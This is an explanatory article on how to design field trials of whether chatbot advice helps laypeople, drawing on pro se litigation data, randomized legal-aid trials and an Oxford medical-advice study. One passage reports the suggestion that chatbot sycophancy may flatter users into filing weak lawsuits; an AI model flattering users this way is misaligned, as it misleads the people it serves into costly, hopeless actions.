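# How to design field evaluations of whether AI advice helps laypeople

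## What a field evaluation is and why easier evidence falls short

In a field evaluation, researchers test whether a form of help works by giving it to people with real problems and seeing what happens to them. Here, the help is advice from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the people are laypeople, who have no professional training in the subject they ask about. Millions of laypeople now take legal, medical, financial and personal problems to chatbots. Whether they end up better off is a separate question from whether the answers are correct, and it is much harder to answer.

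In *The new public defender*, the journalist Marcus describes how Lynn White of Long Beach, California, faced eviction after falling behind on payments for her mobile home. She lost her case with a court-appointed lawyer, then represented herself on appeal, using ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity to look for errors in the judge's decisions, research case law and draft her responses. She got the eviction notice overturned and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. According to Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See*, she told NBC News, "I never, ever, ever, ever could have won this appeal without AI."

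She may be right, but to know, we would have to see how the same appeal would have gone without the chatbot. The local tenant network that had been working with her might have spotted the same errors, or she might have given up and lost the home. Statisticians call this alternative the counterfactual, and the chatbot's effect on White is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. Reporters also look for winners, so a tenant who followed a chatbot's advice and lost would probably not have made the news.

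### Randomization, arms and outcomes

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without AI advice, but a trial can estimate the average difference across many people. Suppose 1,000 tenants with eviction notices agree to take part. A computer randomly assigns 500 to get a chatbot and 500 to get whatever help they would have found anyway. Each group is an arm of the trial, and the group without the chatbot is the comparison arm. Because assignment is random, the two arms start out alike on average, both in the strength of their cases and in things no one thought to measure, like stubbornness or having a cousin who knows the law. If the arms later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot caused the difference.

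The outcome is the result the researchers measure, which here is whether the tenant still has the home six months later. Suppose 225 tenants in the chatbot arm (45%) and 200 in the comparison arm (40%) still have their homes. The estimated effect is five percentage points. Another round of coin tosses would have given a somewhat different estimate, so researchers also report a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, allowing for chance. (Strictly, if researchers repeated the trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.) In this invented trial, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +11 percentage points.

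The interval includes zero, so the trial has a null result, meaning it found no statistically detectable difference. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a true effect of eleven points, which would keep 55 more of every 500 tenants in their homes. People often mistake a null result for proof that the chatbot does nothing.

### Four kinds of evidence

Trials like this are slow and rare, and most of what anyone knows about AI advice comes from cheaper sources.

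The easiest kind of evidence to gather leaves out the layperson. Researchers put questions to a model and grade the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a bar exam this way in 2023, as Marcus notes. Models do worse on harder tests. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that in October 2026 the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which consists of longer, multi-step legal work. (Zhang and colleagues work for a company that publishes its own legal benchmarks.) Tests of the model alone show whether it can produce a good answer to a well-posed question, and they can rule out a model that gets basic eviction law wrong. But they don't include tenants who leave out a crucial fact or miss the filing deadline, so a high score is weak evidence that the model's advice would help tenants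 keep their homes.

A vignette experiment tests people on an invented problem. Participants read a made-up case and decide what they would do, with or without a chatbot, and researchers grade their decisions. An Oxford study of medical advice used this design. Because researchers can assign the chatbot at random and know the right answer to the case they wrote, they can measure whether using the chatbot leads people to better answers. But they can't see what people do about a real problem, such as a dispute with their own landlord. Participants in the experiment have the relevant facts on one page, lose nothing by being wrong, and never have to take a morning off work to appear in court.

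Researchers can also compare people who used AI with people who didn't, or people who had a problem before chatbots existed with people who had it afterwards. These comparisons involve real problems and real outcomes, and where a court or hospital already keeps records, they may cover millions of cases at little cost. Researchers can use them to find out whether something has changed and by how much, but can't easily tell why, because the two groups were different from the start.

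Only a randomized field trial combines real problems and outcomes with a fair comparison. However, it takes months or years, and its result applies most directly to one group of people, one institution and one version of one model. Guessing the result in advance is still risky, because in randomized trials of legal aid, well-regarded help from human lawyers sometimes made no detectable difference to outcomes.

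### Selection bias

The trouble with comparing users and non-users can be put in one line:

*difference between users and non-users = effect of the chatbot on its users + difference that would have existed anyway*

The last term is selection bias. Random assignment makes it zero on average. Without random assignment, it can be positive or negative, and it can be larger than the effect.

An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose 1,000 tenants face eviction, half with a strong defense and half with a weak one. Of the tenants with strong cases, 60% keep their homes, compared with 20% of those with weak cases, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Suppose also that 70% of the tenants with strong cases consult it, perhaps because they sense they have something to fight for, but only 30% of those with weak cases do. Among the 500 users, 240 keep their homes (48%). Among the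 500 non-users, 160 do (32%). The chatbot therefore appears to raise the success rate by 16 percentage points. If the usage rates were reversed, say because no lawyer would take the weak cases, it would appear to lower the success rate by the same amount.

Real users differ in several such ways at once. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, who sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, found none to take the cases, and turned to AI. He has far more energy than the average plaintiff, which should help him whatever tool he uses, but he also had a case that lawyers did not want. Other users may turn to a chatbot because they have a hearing tomorrow and no time for anything else, and their prospects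 are already poor. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, such as the type of case or the district, but court files don't record how determined a plaintiff is.

### What US federal court records can and cannot show

The best-documented example comes from self-represented (pro se) litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analyzed more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoner cases. The self-represented share stayed around 11% for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, mostly in areas like civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing the complaint. The share barely changed in areas such as patents.

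More people were going to court alone. To see whether they were doing any better there, Shah and Levy compared how cases ended, counting only those that closed within 180 days of filing. They also dropped cases too recent to have had the full 180 days, since otherwise the latest figures would contain only the quickest cases.

| How the case ended | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
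| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The table doesn't show whether AI helps people once they are in court, because the two columns may contain different kinds of cases. The number closing within 180 days roughly doubled, so for every 100 cases before there were about 200 after. Judges dismissed 60 of the 100 and 126 of the 200. Half of the 200 might be the kind of case people always filed, and the other half might come from newcomers who would not have sued without AI. The 63% dismissal rate could then arise if AI helped in the usual cases, with judges dismissing 50 of those and 76 of the newcomers' cases, or if AI hurt in the usual cases, with judges dismissing 70 of those and 56 of the newcomers'.

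Shah and Levy take the stable outcomes as a sign that the quality of cases has hardly changed. That inference works only if AI makes no difference to how a given case ends. Inferring from the same percentages that AI doesn't help requires assuming that case quality stayed the same, so the percentages alone can't establish both claims.

A newcomer's alternative was not to sue. Settlements in the 180-day group rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, and some may have gone to people who would otherwise have got nothing. Others paid a $405 filing fee and had their cases dismissed. The win rate is also a weak guide here, because cases that go to trial seldom close within six months.

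It is also uncertain how much of the rise is due to AI. Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and do not claim to identify a causal effect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to household debt and federal agencies' retreat from enforcement in 2025 as other possible causes. The debt explanation fits the records rather poorly. People who fall behind on their debts usually appear in court as defendants, but cases with a self-represented defendant became slightly rarer while those with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled. Weaker enforcement would explain a rise in plaintiffs, but the share had already reached 14.5% in fiscal 2024, before the retreat began.

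Zhang and colleagues compared non-prisoner cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts, presumably because few prisoners can use a chatbot. This is better than a comparison with the past because it accounts for anything that affected both groups in a district equally, though a consumer debt crisis would have affected them differently. Self-representation in non-prisoner cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions, or 5.7 after an adjustment for earlier trends. This strengthens the case that AI brought people into court, but it doesn't show whether they benefited.

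In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found nearly the same rise, from 11.33% to 16.94% of plaintiffs. The study also compares self-represented plaintiffs with one another, all of whom filed after ChatGPT's release. Court records don't show who used AI, so Cohen-Sasson inferred it from style, flagging complaints with unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many of the words that LLMs favor. Among complaints that people wrote freely instead of on a court form, the flagged ones contained more legal citations, and judges dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest.

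The published counts give a rough 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 13 points for that gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the interval doesn't account for selection bias. First-time filers made up 79.4% of the flagged group and 70.2% of the other, so the groups differed in at least one way that could matter in court. There are too few wins to conclude much about win rates. The rate was 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for the others, but only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, and three of those were wins. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from ten points against AI to five in its favor.

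Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for the dismissals. AI may make a case look more legally polished without giving it more merit. It may also let people file weak cases that the work of drafting used to prevent. And because AI systems tend to agree with or flatter their users (sycophancy), a chatbot may encourage a plaintiff whom a lawyer would have warned against suing. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that the study's design cannot separate these explanations. The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, because if weak cases explain the whole gap, the advice may not have harmed anyone's case.

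The flag also counts a plaintiff as a non-user if she researches with AI but writes the complaint in her own words, and it is more likely to catch one who pastes in a chatbot's draft unread. The comparison may therefore be partly between careless users and careful ones. Better detectors would help only somewhat, and they are hard to build for legal prose. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found that existing tools struggle with legal vocabulary and boilerplate. Using their own calibrated method, they found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. As that share grows, the remaining non-users will become a smaller and less typical comparison group.

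To avoid these problems, a trial would have to begin before anyone files a complaint. Researchers would find people with a grievance who had not yet decided whether to sue, offer a chatbot to a random half, and follow everyone, including those who never went to court. If the chatbot led people to file hopeless cases, the chatbot group's results would include the fees and lost months, along with any settlements its users would otherwise have missed.

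## What the randomized legal-aid experiments found

A few legal-aid organizations, which give free help to people who can't afford a lawyer, have let researchers run roughly this kind of trial with human lawyers instead of a chatbot. The lawyers could do things a chatbot can't, such as question a witness or bargain with a landlord's attorney. They changed who won in some of the trials, but in others researchers detected no benefit from being offered a good lawyer.

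### The Harvard unemployment trial

The most surprising result comes from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office that law students run under faculty supervision. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) tested whether the Bureau's help made people more likely to win unemployment benefits. Earlier researchers had compared claimants with and without a representative, and had generally concluded that representation greatly improved the chances of winning. But people who find a lawyer differ from people who don't, and lawyers may choose the stronger cases. Comparisons between users and non-users of AI have the same weakness.

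In Massachusetts, someone who loses a job applies to a state agency for unemployment benefits. A claims adjuster gathers documents and both sides' accounts, then decides whether the worker qualifies. Most disputes are about whether the worker had good reason to quit or the employer had good reason to fire her. The losing side can appeal to an administrative law judge, a hearing officer within the agency, who in effect holds a short new trial. Employers have a reason to contest claims because their taxes rise when former employees claim successfully.

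Students at the Bureau represented claimants at this hearing. Beforehand, a student would copy the agency's file, research the law, look for witnesses and rehearse the client for questioning. At the hearing, the student would examine witnesses and sum up. More people called than the students could represent, so a lottery decided which callers were offered representation. A student explained the study to each caller and asked for consent, and two or three eligible callers out of more than 200 refused. Callers who lost the lottery received the phone numbers of other free services. From the summer of 2008 to the spring of 2010, 207 cases entered the trial, 78 with an offer of representation and 129 without.

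A caller's chance of receiving an offer in the lottery varied with the academic calendar. It was as high as 75% early in a semester, when students wanted cases, but fell to as low as 25% later on and 15% in a few summer cases. Greiner and Pattanayak therefore weighted each case according to how likely it had been to be assigned to its arm. Without the weights, the offer arm would have overrepresented early-semester callers, who might differ from the rest.

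After weighting, 76% of the claimants with an offer won, compared with 72% of those without one. To see whether luck alone could produce such a gap, Greiner and Pattanayak simulated the lottery 500,000 times, assuming the offer changed nobody's result. About half of the simulations produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The 95% interval for the effect runs from 6 percentage points worse to 16 better. Greiner and Pattanayak prefer the narrower range, from 6 points worse to 9 better, given by a statistical model that accounts for the claimants' backgrounds. Even without the model, they put the odds at about 19 to 1 against an improvement of 15 points or more.

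A large gain is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. An offer that raised the chance of winning by 5 percentage points would get benefits for one extra claimant in every 20, and a trial of 207 people would usually fail to detect that effect.

The offer had a much clearer effect on time. Claimants with an offer waited an average of 53 days from their first interview to a decision, compared with 37 days for the others. Because a few cases took far longer than the rest, Greiner and Pattanayak analyzed the logarithm of the waiting time, which reduces the influence of those cases and expresses the effect as a ratio. The offer multiplied the wait by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 1.7. Fewer than one in a hundred of the redrawn lotteries produced a difference that large. The likely cause is that students ask for postponements because they need time to investigate and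 prepare. By 1989, the US Department of Labor had questioned whether representation would slow these hearings without changing their results.

### Who the delay hurt

Whether a longer wait does harm depends on who is waiting. When the agency has refused a claim, it pays nothing while the appeal is pending. If the claimant wins, she gets everything owed since the date of her claim, so she loses almost no money overall. But she goes an extra week or two without benefits soon after losing her job, when rent is due and she may have no other income. Under federal rules, states are expected to decide 60% of these appeals within 30 days. Massachusetts decided 17% that quickly in 2009, during the recession, so many claimants were already waiting too long before any student asked for a postponement.

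Greiner and Pattanayak estimate that about a third of the Bureau's clients had received a wrong refusal that a judge would later reverse. If the offer only postponed that reversal, these people would have been better off without it, at least financially. But the evidence about the 126 refused claimants in the trial is less firm than the overall result. Those with an offer won 70% of the time and waited 46 days on average, while those without one won 65% of the time and waited 38. The redrawn lotteries produced a difference in waiting this large 16% of the time, although two other statistical methods pointed to a real delay. Greiner and Pattanayak also recorded only when the judge decided, so they had to assume that a later decision meant a later check.

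For the other 81 claimants, delay may have been welcome. The agency had approved their benefits, and the state kept paying while the employer appealed. If the claimant lost, the state would try to recover the money, but it didn't always succeed. The offer delayed these cases more than the others. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that the Bureau's clients as a group might have been better off financially without the offer. That is much more plausible for the wrongly refused claimants than for the whole group, since part of the delay worked in the clients' favor.

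### Why the offer may not have changed who won

Greiner and Pattanayak doubt that the students were bad at the job. The Bureau had about four applicants for every place, experienced staff supervised the work, and an official who decides these appeals told them, "The Harvard kids know their cases." They offer three other explanations.

The callers may have been people who would have done well anyway. To reach the Bureau, a claimant had to read the agency's letter, find the number and phone in time, and someone who manages that can probably also find a document or persuade a former colleague to testify. The win rates fit this idea. Claimants in the comparison arm won 65% of the appeals they brought themselves, against 47% statewide, and 83% of the appeals employers brought, against 75% statewide. But the statewide figures include other regions and other kinds of dispute, and some claimants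 in the comparison arm had found lawyers elsewhere, so the callers' own abilities may account for only part of the gap.

The hearing may also have been easy to handle alone. The claims adjuster had collected the main documents before it began. The judge questioned each witness first, and may have taken extra care with people who had no representative. In an ordinary American court, the parties do much of this work.

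Finally, the disputes may have been simple. The Bureau's cases rarely needed expert testimony, and a student could prepare a case in a few weeks. But specialists disagree about how complex unemployment law is.

If the callers were unusually capable, the Bureau should look for clients who would never have phoned, but if the hearing was easy for almost everyone, the students would be more useful in another court. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary from a research center that specializes in randomized trials, divides potential clients into those who will win regardless, those who will lose regardless, and those who will win only if they have a representative. Representation can add wins only in the last group, so even a skilled office can have almost no effect if few of its callers belong to that group.

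Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that the way clients reached the Bureau mattered a good deal, but they could not test this. They divided the cases in more than a dozen ways, looking for a group that the offer had helped. Under one of their two methods, the results came close to statistical significance for women, Black claimants and people whose employers had fired them. They passed these results on to the Bureau as ideas for a future trial, because searching that many groups is likely to turn up something by chance.

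### The critics and the comparison arm

The sharpest objections were to the trial's comparison of claimants who were offered a representative with claimants who weren't. More than 90% of those with an offer had a representative, but so did about 39% of those without an offer, who had found help elsewhere. Many readers of early drafts told Greiner and Pattanayak to ignore the offers and compare claimants who had a representative with those who didn't.

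Greiner and Pattanayak refused to sort people by whether they had a lawyer, which would have brought back the selection bias that the lottery had removed. In their view, someone who keeps calling around after the Bureau says no is a "Go-Getter", and the persistence that helps this person find a lawyer probably helps at the hearing too.

In a 2011 online response, Bob Sable disputed the idea that claimants who lost the lottery but found help elsewhere were unusually persistent. According to Greiner and Pattanayak, he said the Bureau's students sometimes gave these claimants' names to another provider, Greater Boston Legal Services, which then phoned them and offered to help. Those claimants needed no special persistence, so the critics' comparison would seem fair. Greiner and Pattanayak reply that the students passed on only some names and had no policy for choosing them. A student might well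 have picked the callers with the most sympathetic stories, who might also have had the strongest cases.

They are right that this doesn't justify the critics' comparison. But if a second provider was phoning people who had lost the lottery, as Sable's account suggests, the trial partly compared one free legal service with another. The offer changed whether someone had a representative for only about half of the claimants. If having a representative raised the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the offer would raise it by only about 5, close to the gap that Greiner and Pattanayak observed.

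They reply that the contrast between the arms was large enough to reveal the delay, so it would probably have revealed a large effect on winning too. A modest effect is still possible. When they estimated the effect of having a representative, rather than of being offered one, the 95% interval ran from 14 points worse to 23 points better, which is too wide to be useful.

### New York, Zenith and Gotham

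*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomized trial of legal help for low-income tenants in New York City's Housing Court. Judges entered final judgments against 22% of the tenants with lawyers and 51% of those without. Greiner and Pattanayak note that 44% of the tenants assigned a lawyer ended up without one, because the program at first tried to sort cases by need and later gave this up. They still consider the trial one of only two trustworthy earlier studies of lawyers' effects, out of dozens.

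New York later introduced free lawyers for low-income tenants in stages, though without random assignment. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, which uses records from 2016 to 2019, found that tenants who gained lawyers faced fewer eviction warrants and smaller money judgments, consistent with the earlier randomized evidence from the city.

The other study that Greiner and Pattanayak trust appears in Stapleton and Teitelbaum's 1972 book, *In Defense of Youth*. Stapleton and Teitelbaum ran trials in two cities, which they called Zenith and Gotham, and randomly offered lawyers to young people facing delinquency proceedings. According to *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), the offer reduced the delinquency rate from 56% to 40% in Zenith but had no discernible effect in Gotham.

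Lawyers whom young people in the comparison arm found on their own can't explain why the results differed between the two cities. Among those without an offer, 39% found a lawyer in Zenith and only 11% did in Gotham. Among those with an offer, about 83% had a lawyer in both cities. So the offer increased the share with a lawyer more in Gotham, where it had no detectable effect on results.

Stapleton and Teitelbaum attributed the contrast to how the courtrooms operated. Proceedings in Gotham were informal and centered on the judge. Lawyers there felt unable to press their clients' rights, for example by objecting to hearsay or advising a client to stay silent, which took away much of their usefulness.

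### Two eviction courts in Massachusetts

Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy found a similar contrast in two eviction trials of their own. A Boston Bar Association task force wanted to find out whether some tenants need a lawyer for their whole case. Funders paid for pilot programs in two courts. Smeallie (2012), in *Expanding Lawyer for Day at Housing Court*, identifies them as Quincy District Court and the Northeast Housing Court.

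Both trials compared having a lawyer with having access to more limited legal help. Almost all tenants whose landlords had sued them could first go to a clinic, where lawyers explained eviction law and helped with two forms, an answer to the landlord's claims and a request for information from the landlord. Filing the request postponed the eviction trial by two weeks.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports the District Court trial, which randomly offered some of the 129 tenants a lawyer for the whole case. The others had little help beyond the clinic. In the Housing Court trial, 85 people were offered a lawyer for the whole case, and the other 99 were referred to a "lawyer for the day". This lawyer typically met the tenant in the hallway for 10 to 25 minutes, then represented her in that day's negotiations and mediation, but could not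 file motions or speak for her before the judge. Lawyers spent an average of about 12.4 hours per person in the first group and an estimated 1.7 in the second.

| | District Court: full lawyer offered | District Court: clinic only | Housing Court: full lawyer offered | Housing Court: lawyer for the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant kept the home | 66% | 38% | 33% | 34% |
| Average months of rent saved | 9.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
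| Tenant's side demanded a jury trial | 81% | 74% | 18% | 9% |
| Tenant's motions before judgment, per case | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The District Court effect is very large for a social program. In the slides for Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy's *Randomized Evaluation in Access To Justice* (2013), the 95% interval for the offer's effect on keeping the home is an increase of 17 to 39 percentage points. The saving in rent is less certain. It varied enormously from case to case, and the interval for the difference runs from less than one month of rent to about 13 months.

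Lawyers also lengthened the average District Court case from 69 to 104 days. For someone facing eviction, an extra month of litigation can mean an extra month at home. A researcher who counted delay as a harm in the unemployment trial and reused that measure here would have recorded a benefit as a harm.

In Housing Court, Greiner and colleagues detected no difference between people offered a full lawyer and the others on any outcome they measured. For keeping the home, their statistical model gives an interval from 9 percentage points better with the full lawyer to 7 points worse. The raw percentages give a wider interval, from roughly 13 points better to 15 points worse. The full lawyer also did not clearly keep disputes out of court. Among the people who had asked for help before their landlord sued, about half of the trial, 50% of those offered a full lawyer ended up in court, compared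 with 60% of the others, but there were too few cases to detect anything but a very large effect.

Smeallie concludes from the two pilots that many vulnerable tenants without lawyers lose homes they could have kept. The District Court results support this, but the Housing Court results can't, because both groups there had access to some help from a lawyer, and more help made no visible difference.

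### What may explain the contrast between the courts

On an optimistic reading of the Housing Court result, a clinic and a brief hallway meeting may have given tenants everything a full lawyer could, in about a seventh of the hours. Only 57% of the tenants who could have used the lawyer for the day did so, yet their arm of the study did as well as the other.

The table casts some doubt on this. If the limited help in Housing Court had been as good as strong full representation, both Housing Court arms might have resembled the District Court tenants with lawyers. Instead they resembled the District Court tenants who had only the clinic. In all three groups, about a third kept their homes and the average saving was less than two months' rent. The comparison is risky, as Greiner and colleagues acknowledge, because the tenants and landlords differed between the courts. But any explanation has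 to account for the poor results of tenants with full representation in Housing Court, as well as the lack of a difference between the arms.

The programs chose their clients differently. The District Court provider wrote to individual tenants soon after their landlords sued, and took only cases it thought full representation by a lawyer could turn from a loss into a win. The Housing Court provider waited for people to call, required them to come to its office, and turned few away. Its clients, like the Harvard callers, may therefore have been people who could cope alone, and many may also have had cases no lawyer could win. The provider thought the lack of screening largely explained the null result.

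Greiner and colleagues doubt this explanation because they think even a mixture of winnable and hopeless cases should have produced some difference between the arms, and the results were almost identical. But such a mixture could produce an average effect that the study can't clearly rule out. If a third of the Housing Court cases were like those in District Court, where the offer raised the share of tenants keeping their homes by 28 points, and a lawyer could change nothing in the rest, the average effect would be about 9 points. That is at the very edge of the interval from their model and well within the range consistent with the raw percentages.

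The courts also worked differently. In Housing Court, almost every dispute went to a court employee called a housing specialist before reaching the judge. The specialists called their work mediation, but they also investigated the facts, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Only seven of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence. If the specialist largely determined the settlement, a lawyer had little room to improve it, much as in Gotham. The District Court judge also pushed people to settle, but the parties negotiated in the hallway first, usually without a mediator.

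The lawyers in the two courts also behaved differently. The Housing Court lawyers tried to broker deals and avoided annoying the judge or the landlord's attorney. The District Court lawyers demanded juries and filed motions, which made cases slower and more expensive for the landlord. Asking for a jury can't have been enough by itself, because 74% of the tenants who had only the clinic's help also asked for one, and most of them lost their homes. Greiner and colleagues suggest that landlords take the threat of a jury trial more seriously when it comes from a lawyer.

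That is plausible, but the lawyers who fought harder may also have been more skilled. Some people who heard the results called the Housing Court trial unfair because its lawyers were not veteran housing specialists. Greiner and colleagues reply that a program giving every tenant a lawyer would have to employ ordinary lawyers too. This is a good defense of the trial as a test of such a program, but it doesn't show how much of the contrast came from skill and how much from style. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* notes that the researchers could not separate the effects of more legal help and the lawyers' approach.

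Each trial gives a fair estimate of the effect of offering legal help in one place. But tenants weren't randomly assigned to courts, and lawyers weren't randomly assigned to litigate more or less aggressively, so comparing the two places has the same weaknesses as comparing court records from before and after AI. The courts differed in their clients, procedures, lawyers and comparison arms, so we can't tell from two results which of these differences mattered.

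The trials show that good legal help can fail to change outcomes, and that experts may not predict this. Before the Housing Court trial, Greiner and colleagues expected that offering tenants full representation by a lawyer would keep more of them in their homes, but they found no evidence that it did.

Someone planning an evaluation of AI advice has even less evidence to work from. People who consult a chatbot about an eviction have sought help, like the Harvard callers, and many might have managed without it. The same chatbot could help more if it reached tenants who would never have thought to use it. It could also help less than a lawyer in courts where landlords concede only because they expect the tenant to go to trial.

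## How a correct answer gets lost between model and user

In the legal-aid trials, a lawyer found out the facts, decided what to do and then did it. A layperson with a chatbot has to do much of this work herself. Take a tenant who has just received an eviction notice. For the chatbot to help her keep her home, five things have to go right:

1. She tells it the facts that matter, such as the date on the notice.
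2. The model gives a correct answer.
3. She picks out the part that applies to her, perhaps that she must file a form by Friday.
4. She files the form in time.
5. The court responds in a way that leaves her better off.

If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed for about 33% of tenants (0.8^5). The chatbot's effect would be even smaller, since some of those tenants would have filed the form without it.

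Tests of the model alone cover only the second step. In Gotham, where lawyers felt unable to press their clients' rights, help seems to have failed at the fifth step. The best evidence on the first three steps comes from medicine.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

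The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action for each, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list. Three arms each had a different LLM to consult: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the comparison arm could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each arm produced 600 answers.

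When the researchers gave GPT-4o the full text of a scenario, it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, but people using the LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of LLM users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that they named one in a little under half of their answers.

Participants' choice of care did not detectably differ between the arms. Across all arms, they chose the same care as the doctors 43% of the time, and they tended to underestimate the urgency with or without an LLM. This null result matters more than the difference in naming medical conditions, because someone with bleeding around the brain needs to get to a hospital even if she can't name the problem. But with 600 answers per arm, the study could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points.

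The models were also worse at this part of the task. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right care 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. Someone who always copied Llama 3's choice would have beaten the average participant by about six percentage points.

### Where the answers went missing

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so we can see roughly where the correct answers disappeared.

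| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell by 29 percentage points before the answer reached the participant's screen, and by at least another 31 between the screen and the participant's final answer. With Command R+, the drop was smaller during the conversation and larger afterwards. The figures for the later drop are probably too low, because some participants will have thought of a relevant condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

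The earlier loss may partly reflect what people asked. The researchers asked the models directly for conditions, whereas a participant might ask only whether to see a doctor, and get sound advice without a diagnosis. But the transcripts show that users also left out facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, one for each model in each scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

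In the most alarming example, two people consulted GPT-4o about the headache. Both described terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, though Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as inconsistency in the model. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache began, so the failure occurred partly in the first step and partly in the second.

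Doctors take a patient's history because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched their final diagnosis.

People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The psychologists Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde and their colleagues asked 500 people to write symptom reports, leading some to believe that a chatbot would read them and others that a doctor would. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), the reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency and about a tenth shorter, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations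 with LLMs, also suggests that users leave out context without meaning to, so the omissions in the Oxford study were probably not just a product of role-play.

Missing facts are a weaker explanation for correct answers lost after the conversation, because participants could read the relevant condition in the chat. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have been almost as accurate. *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article by a GP who co-authored the study, reports that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis.

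They may also have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models by quality, but the laypeople liked all three about equally. This fits what happened in the Oxford study, though ten lay raters, most of them young and well educated, are too few to support a firm conclusion.

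### Why exams and simulated users did not predict this

In an exam question, someone has already selected the relevant facts, put them into medical language and listed possible answers, so the model never has to gather missing information.

Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60%. But their scores on the questions for a scenario were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used the same model for that scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while the people using it were right less than 20% of the time. The size of the gap between the models' scores and people's accuracy is more persuasive than the lack of correlation, because the scores for some scenarios are very noisy. Only six of the questions were about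 tinnitus, and only ten were about bleeding around the brain.

*ChatBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern for benchmark questions that people answered with and without AI. People often did better with AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself. A model's own accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how much it would improve people's answers. The correlation was 0.26, so accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variation in improvement.

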